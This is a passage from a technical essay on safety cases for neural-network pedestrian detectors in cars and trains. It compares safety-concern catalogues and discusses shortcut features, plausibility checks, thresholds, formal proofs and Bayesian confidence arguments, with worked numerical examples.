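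$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{\text{outside}} H_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all}} H_{ij}}$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an indistinct person on the pavement, the hypothetical detector gets 1.2 points from the person and 2 from the pavement. If the heatmap shows this correctly and the pavement lies outside the box, the share outside the box is 2/3.2, or about 63%.

A bounding box around a person is a rectangle, so it includes some pavement around the feet, and the network can use that pavement without penalty. Precise outlines would help, but each position in the later layers of a network combines information from a large part of the image. A heatmap can therefore cover only the person while the values at those positions still depend on the pavement.

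Concept-based losses have a similar gap. Training a detector to represent heads and legs gives it good evidence, and Feifel's body-part detector transferred somewhat better from artificial to real streets, but such a loss doesn't stop the network from using the pavement too. Engineers also need to look for a pavement concept and measure how strongly the pedestrian score depends on it. In the example, that dependence is 2 and should be close to 0.

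*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* describes a method that takes less computation: retraining only the last layer on a small data set without the spurious correlation. This reduced classifiers' reliance on background and texture. For the invented detector, it would mean keeping *P* and *K* and learning new weights to replace 4 and 2. The data are hard to obtain because the team has to know which correlation to exclude.

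For texture, Houben and colleagues describe a method that needs less prior knowledge. It computes simple statistics of how often particular grey levels occur next to each other and trains the network so that its decisions don't correlate with them. There is little evidence that it works for pedestrian detectors, as is the case for most of the robust training methods in their survey.

### Checking the output

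Plausibility checks compare a network's output with what is physically possible, without changing the network. Willers and colleagues and Schwalbe's 2020 paper both give the example of a pedestrian who disappears in plain view. This check suits the pavement shortcut well. When an indistinct person steps off the kerb, the invented detector's score drops from 0.2 to −1.8 and the detection vanishes. A monitor can flag this because a person cannot disappear within a tenth of a second, and the car can slow down.

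The check works only if the detector found the person earlier. Someone who is already on the carriageway when they come into view, or who is walking along a country road, never produces a detection that could vanish. Trackers also keep lost objects only briefly. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in the three seconds that a tracker might keep a lost person.

Rules that reject detections can do harm if they exclude situations that are unlikely but possible. Rejecting a detection of a person floating above a roof is safe enough, but a rule against pedestrians on motorways would repeat the network's shortcut in conventional code and discard correct detections of people who have left a broken-down car.

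Ghost detections caused by a shortcut may also look plausible. People often stand below traffic lights, and the network may predict a normal height there, so no rule about size or position would reject the detection. Lidar could show that the space is empty. It could also reveal a solid object on the carriageway where the camera network detects nobody, and the car could then brake without identifying the object as a pedestrian.

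## Whether a catalogue can support a safety case

An engineer who has worked through a catalogue ends up with separate results, such as a robustness test, a recalibrated confidence score and a folder of heatmaps. A safety case has to connect these results to the claim that the car is acceptably safe, and that argument can fail even if every result is good.

### The five concerns in each catalogue

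The table lists each catalogue's names for the five concerns rooted in the network and the measures that go with them. For KI Absicherung, the table combines the merged list with the families of methods in the partners' 2021 survey. ISO/PAS 8800 has no column because developers who follow it pair measures with the requirements of their own system.

| Concern | Willers and colleagues (Bosch, 2020) | Abrecht and colleagues (Bosch, 2024) | KI Absicherung | Rail project safe.trAIn |
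|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Unrepresentative data; changing world. Six measures | Four concerns, from an incomplete ODD to a changing world. No pairing | Unrepresentative data; shift over time. Data set optimisation | Insufficient representation: methods available. Data drift: methods not applied. Concept drift: judged irrelevant |
| Brittleness | Same name. Five measures | Same name. No pairing | Same name. Robust training, defences against attacks | Lack of robustness. Robustness tests |
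| Unreliable confidence | Same name. Three measures | Uncertainty is hard to quantify. No pairing | Same name. Monte Carlo dropout, calibration | Uncertainty. Not addressed |
| Limited inspectability | Incomprehensible behaviour. Grey-box methods only | Incomprehensibility. No pairing | Incomprehensible behaviour. Heatmaps, stand-in models | Lack of explainability; unsuitable transparency. Evaluations, user manual |
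| Spurious features | No entry | Spread over brittleness, data bias and mismatched intentions. No pairing | No entry in the merged list | No entry |

Brittleness, confidence and inspectability appear in every column under similar names. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the KI Absicherung list and the list by Schnitzer and colleagues both build on Bosch's 2020 catalogue.

Two teams would treat a network's confidence differently depending on which catalogue they used. Willers and colleagues pair confidence output with both of their entries on distribution shift, so a team using their table might rely on low confidence to warn the car about unfamiliar streets. In safe.trAIn, the reliability of the network's uncertainty was still an open concern when the project ended, so a rail team would have to treat the same warning as unproven and find another protection, such as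 a second sensor.

The work required for inspectability also differs between the Bosch and rail entries. Under the Bosch entry, engineers examine the network with heatmaps. The rail entry on transparency leads to a user manual, which helps the people who operate the train but won't explain why a detector missed someone.

The gap is largest for spurious features. A pedestrian detector that relies on pavements would pass three of the four columns without anyone having to test it on people in the carriageway.

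### Nobody can show that a list is complete

The simplest safety argument from a catalogue would be that it lists every way a network can be unsafe, that each one is under control, and that the network is therefore safe. The missing entry for spurious features shows how easily a catalogue can be incomplete.

Sämann and colleagues argue that their five categories are comprehensive because a weakness has to become apparent when the input changes, when someone questions the network's inner workings, in the prediction, or in the demands on the hardware, and they have a category for each of these. But the categories cover only weaknesses of the network itself, so they leave out wrong labels and leaked test images. A category can also include weaknesses that nobody can test for. "Lack of robustness", for example, includes disturbances that nobody has thought of.

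The same difficulty arises when engineers break a concern down. Schnitzer and colleagues list the natural disturbances their track detector has to withstand, but admit that it is difficult to show that such a list is complete. They therefore add the goal that a "counterfactual analysis" finds no unknown weaknesses, which the detector meets by scoring above a threshold on a set of examples made for this purpose. A good score shows only that the people who made the examples found nothing serious, so the detector could still have weaknesses they missed.

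Schnitzer and colleagues point out that every top-down safety case has this problem. A fault tree for a brake can also lack a branch, but engineers have much longer experience of how brakes fail than of how neural networks fail.

A better reply is that the list need not be complete at release. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the system in the field, and they can add new weaknesses as they appear. How well this works depends on how often a weakness shows up, how far the fleet drives and how long an update takes. If a weakness shows up once per 10 million kilometres, a hundred test cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would need 500 days to cover that distance. Ten thousand customers who each drive 50 kilometres a day would cover it in 20 days. If the manufacturer then needs three months for an update, the weakness will show up another four or five times on average,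 unless the manufacturer restricts the function in the meantime.

Monitoring is therefore a good way to handle weaknesses that usually end in a near miss, but a poor one when the first occurrence is likely to kill somebody. The manufacturer also has to notice the event, and may not if the system confidently fails to detect an object.

A complete catalogue of safety concerns doesn't help if engineers apply it to too few networks. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception network checks lane markings and road geometry. If it wrongly classifies the road as suitable, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer.

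Their hazard analysis under ISO 26262 gave this function the lowest rating, "quality management", because the driver remains responsible. Components with that rating often get no detailed safety analysis. But their analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same error could cause severe injuries and that drivers could not always control it, so the remaining risk must be assessed. A team that used the ISO 26262 rating to decide which networks to check against a catalogue would have skipped this one.

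The catalogue's completeness matters less if the main claim of the safety case does not depend on it. Engineers can base that claim on the system's measured performance and use the catalogue to list reasons why the measurement might be misleading. A missing entry then leaves a doubt unexamined, but the argument keeps its main support. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly write that dealing with the concerns strengthens confidence in the safety case but gives no estimate of the probability of harm.

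### When a concern counts as mitigated

Willers and colleagues could not say when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, and hoped that standards committees would collect suitable processes and thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues required a threshold for each measurement but warned that fixed thresholds for a single component could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of confidence. They wanted safety, AI and railway experts to judge the results together and record their reasons.

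For some thresholds, even the choice of what to measure is doubtful. One requirement for the track detector is that people review more than *x*% of the labels, but the strength of this check depends much more on the number of labels reviewed than on the percentage. If *x* is 1 and the data set has 100,000 labels, reviewers check 1,000 of them. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the labels are wrong. In a data set of 5,000 labels, 1% is 50, and finding no errors in those would show with the same confidence only that fewer than about 6% are wrong.

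Engineers can instead start from the risk that society accepts. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 allows for this:

- The new system is, overall, at least as good as the existing one.
- Its benefits outweigh the risks it introduces.
- The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face.

Engineers then turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for particular classes of scenario.

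Here is how that might work for a pedestrian detector, with invented numbers. The manufacturer accepts one failure to brake for a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres. A car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres, or 10,000 times over that distance, so the whole system may miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If lidar detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera network misses, the network may miss one in 100. If lidar detects only 90 of them, because fog impairs both sensors, the network may miss only one in 1,000.

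The threshold for the network has changed tenfold although the network is the same. No catalogue can contain this threshold, because it depends on the rest of the car. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Link*, criticise existing safety cases for perception components on this point. Driving systems have safety requirements for the whole system, but these safety cases cover only one component and omit the argument that connects the two. They propose a template for this argument in which each level follows from the one below by deduction.

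This approach gives a limit on missed people but little guidance on how large a calibration error or a reality gap may be. Those matter only through their effect on missed people and on the parts of the car that use the network's output. For such concerns, a team can apply the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and continue with a measure until further gains are no longer worth the cost. If successive rounds of training reduced misses from 100 to 60, 55 and 54 per 10,000 people, it would be reasonable to stop there. But 54 misses could still be far too many, so the team also needs the system-level limit.

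### Evidence that does not add up

Mitigations can get in each other's way, so a team has to test the final combination. Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, wrote down what has to be true before test results support a safety claim. In simplified form, the condition for *n* pieces of evidence is

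$$E_1(s_1) > t_1 \;\text{ and }\; \dots \;\text{ and }\; E_n(s_n) > t_n \;\Rightarrow\; P(G) > p$$

Each *E* is a score on a sample *s*, and *t* is the score the team demands. *G* is the guarantee, for example that the network detects a partly hidden pedestrian, and *p* is the required probability that it holds under the stated assumptions. It is fairly easy to measure the left side but difficult to justify the arrow.

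Passing separate tests for two safety concerns may not show that a detector is safe when both occur together. A detector that finds 98% of fully visible people in fog and 98% of partly hidden people in clear weather would pass a fog test and an occlusion test, each with a 95% pass mark. It might still find only 40% of partly hidden people in fog, because the visible part of the body has too little contrast.

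Burton and colleagues argue that to justify the step from evidence to a guarantee, engineers have to show that the sample can reveal the relevant faults, that it represents the real inputs, that the score is related to the guarantee, and that the results extend to causes of failure nobody has identified. They find weak points in every technique they examine. An ordinary test set reveals realistic errors but probably has the same biases as the training data. Robustness analysis finds a different type of error, but only for disturbances that someone has defined.

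Burton and colleagues applied the question about revealing faults to SqueezeNet, a small network trained on CityPersons street scenes. They looked for outputs of its inner layers that respond to the lower half of the body. Ten such outputs were active there for 80% to 85% of the people they examined. When they masked the lower half of each detected person, the figure fell to 5% to 25%. They conclude that the network has learned to respond to particular body parts, and that counting missed people in a test set would not have shown this.

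The result is less informative than it seems, because an output that responds to legs should stop responding once the legs are covered, whether or not the detector needs that output. In the experiment's example picture, the network still found a woman whose lower half was masked. The experiment does support sorting partly hidden people in the test data by which part of the body is hidden.

Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw, just as redundant networks can. If three methods each fail to expose an unsafe detector 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if they all use the same images, and there is a 5% chance that those images are too unrepresentative for any of the methods to expose the problem, all three fail about 5.1% of the time. Adding more methods that use the same images would hardly reduce that figure.

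### A proof about a pedestrian detector

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) checked whether the conclusion of one small safety argument follows from its premises. The argument concerns people whom a detector has found but whose bounding boxes are in the wrong place or too small.

They first replace intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of a good box. If a planner treats everything outside the box as free space and keeps no extra distance, the box must contain the whole person, and IoU does not measure whether it does. Suppose a person fills a rectangle of 50 by 150 pixels. A predicted box of 40 by 150 pixels inside that rectangle has an IoU of 0.8 but leaves part of the person uncovered. A box of 100 by 200 pixels around the person has an IoU of 0.375, yet the planner would avoid the person.

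Their remedy is to enlarge every box. They use the training images to measure how much each predicted box would have to grow to contain the labelled one. In their example, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as high. The software then makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, the largest values found. Each box now covers 2.28 times its original area, so a car may brake for people who are not in its way.

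The first version of the safety argument has two claims and a conclusion:

- **E1.** The training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
- **E2.** On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.
- **G1.** In the ODD, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.

Most readers would probably accept this. Cheng and colleagues translated the three statements into logical formulas and tried to derive G1 with PVS, a program for constructing and checking proofs. E1 and E2 were not enough. E2 is about labels and G1 is about people, and nothing in the argument connected them. The proof needed two further claims:

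- **E3.** On the training data, the label always contains the actual pedestrian.
- **E4.** If box A covers box B, and B covers C, then A covers C.

E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged box covers the real person on every training image. E1 extends this to every image in the ODD.

E3 is Bosch's concern about poor labels, and E1 contains most of what the catalogues list under unrepresentative data. An engineer with a catalogue could therefore have noticed that the argument ignored label quality. The proof shows exactly where label quality enters the argument and how good the labels must be for the argument to hold. Using a catalogue and a proof together seems better than using either alone.

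The proof establishes only that G1 follows from the claims, and E1 is a very strong claim. Formally, it requires everything true of all training images to be true of all images in the ODD. All training images belong to the training set, so E1, read literally, is true only if the training set contains every image the car could record in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that E1 is extremely strong and chose it to keep the example simple. They plan to replace it with claims that engineers can measure.

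A weaker claim is possible. If engineers measure 10,000 boxes that come independently from the same distribution as the next one, the chance that the next box needs to be widened more than any of them is at most one in 10,001. The same applies to height, so if the engineers enlarge the next box by the largest amounts they measured, the chance that it is still too small is at most about one in 5,000. They have to measure on images the network was not trained on, because its boxes usually fit the training images better. The bound also covers only people whom the network detects, since a missed person has no box to enlarge.

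### Why a confidence calculation was too optimistic

Safety engineers can use Dempster–Shafer theory, as the KI Absicherung partners did, to calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in each claim. But in an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone who is 100% confident in claims E1 and E2 would calculate 100% confidence in conclusion G1, although G1 does not follow from them.

The error is harder to notice with less extreme numbers. Suppose the team is 90% confident in E1 and 95% confident in E2, and the argument needs both. If the doubts are independent, multiplying gives about 86%. Adding E3 at 80% reduces this to about 68%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound. The calculation includes only the claims that someone has written down, so the same caution applies to any score calculated from a catalogue with a missing entry.

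*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a similar criticism, that evidence such as a network's robustness around one input can't justify a claim about the whole system. It responds with conservative Bayesian inference. Development work such as formal verification gives some initial confidence that the failure rate is low, and test results then raise or lower that confidence. Engineers rarely know enough to state a full probability distribution for the failure rate, so the method uses the least favourable distribution consistent with what they know.

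For example, a team might be 80% confident before testing that its detector misses at most one person in 10,000, and know nothing else. It then tests 1,000 independent, representative pedestrians without a miss. The least favourable assumption is that the miss rate is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001. The confidence that it is at most one in 1,000 is then at least

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9999^{1000}}{0.8 \times 0.9999^{1000} + 0.2 \times 0.999^{1000}} \approx 0.91$$

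Without any initial confidence, the same test would support this claim at only about 63%, and with an initial confidence of 50%, at 71%. The argument therefore depends heavily on a number that experts have to estimate. A catalogue could plausibly help justify that number, because a team that has dealt with the known concerns has better grounds for its initial 80%, but nobody has a rule for turning a completed catalogue into a percentage.

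### Models that drive end to end

The lists assume one network that passes detected objects to other parts of the car. In 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues still divide perception into separate stages. An end-to-end model may not have these stages, which changes several of the concerns.

Cheng's argument, for example, has no equivalent for a model that outputs a path without boxes. The engineers would have to show that the planned path keeps clear of every pedestrian, so they would still need to label the pedestrians in the test data. If the car swerves, they can't tell from the path alone whether the model missed someone or detected the person and misjudged the distance. Developers can train the model to output detected objects as well, but they then have to show that the path depends on that output.

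Distribution shift is harder to control in an end-to-end driving model because the model influences its own future inputs. A pedestrian detector's output doesn't affect the next image it receives. But if an end-to-end model steers slightly too far to the left, the next image comes from a position that the human drivers in the training data may rarely have been in, which makes another error more likely. Tests on recorded drives don't reveal this because the recording continues along the human driver's path. Abrecht and colleagues excluded systems with such a feedback loop from their list.

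Methods for estimating confidence also need to change. An ensemble can average its members' estimates of the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. But if half of its members plan to pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right, the average path goes straight into it. Both plans may be good, so disagreement is no longer a clear sign that the models are unsure.

Other entries carry over almost unchanged. Leakage affects end-to-end models too, as experiments by Poh and colleagues showed. Spurious features also remain a problem. A model can do well on many recordings by continuing whatever the car is already doing, and recordings where this fails are rare.

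### Large pretrained models

The concerns still apply to perception networks built on a large pretrained model, but engineers have fewer ways to address them because they did not choose the original training data and may not have access to it.

The rail list fits this situation better than Bosch's because it includes untrustworthy data sources and poorly understood data as separate concerns. Safe.trAIn dealt with both through reviews and documentation, which are hard to produce for another company's data. The team also could not easily rule out leakage, because that data might include photographs of the streets in its test set.

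Some of the proposed evidence, such as the rail method's test of how much wrong labels matter, requires retraining. A team could retrain the layers it adds to a pretrained model, but retraining the pretrained model itself would require the original data and a great deal of computing power.

The older lists did not have to consider text prompts. If a model that accepts them helps to detect obstacles, the prompt is part of the design because, as Gavrikov and colleagues found, it can shift the model's reliance on texture or shape. Changing the prompt could invalidate earlier test results even if the model's parameters stay the same.

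Shared models also weaken the argument from redundancy. If two networks that check each other use the same pretrained model, a gap in its training can affect both, even if different teams built the remaining layers. The five concerns describe one network at a time, so a team could address every concern for both networks without measuring how often they fail together.
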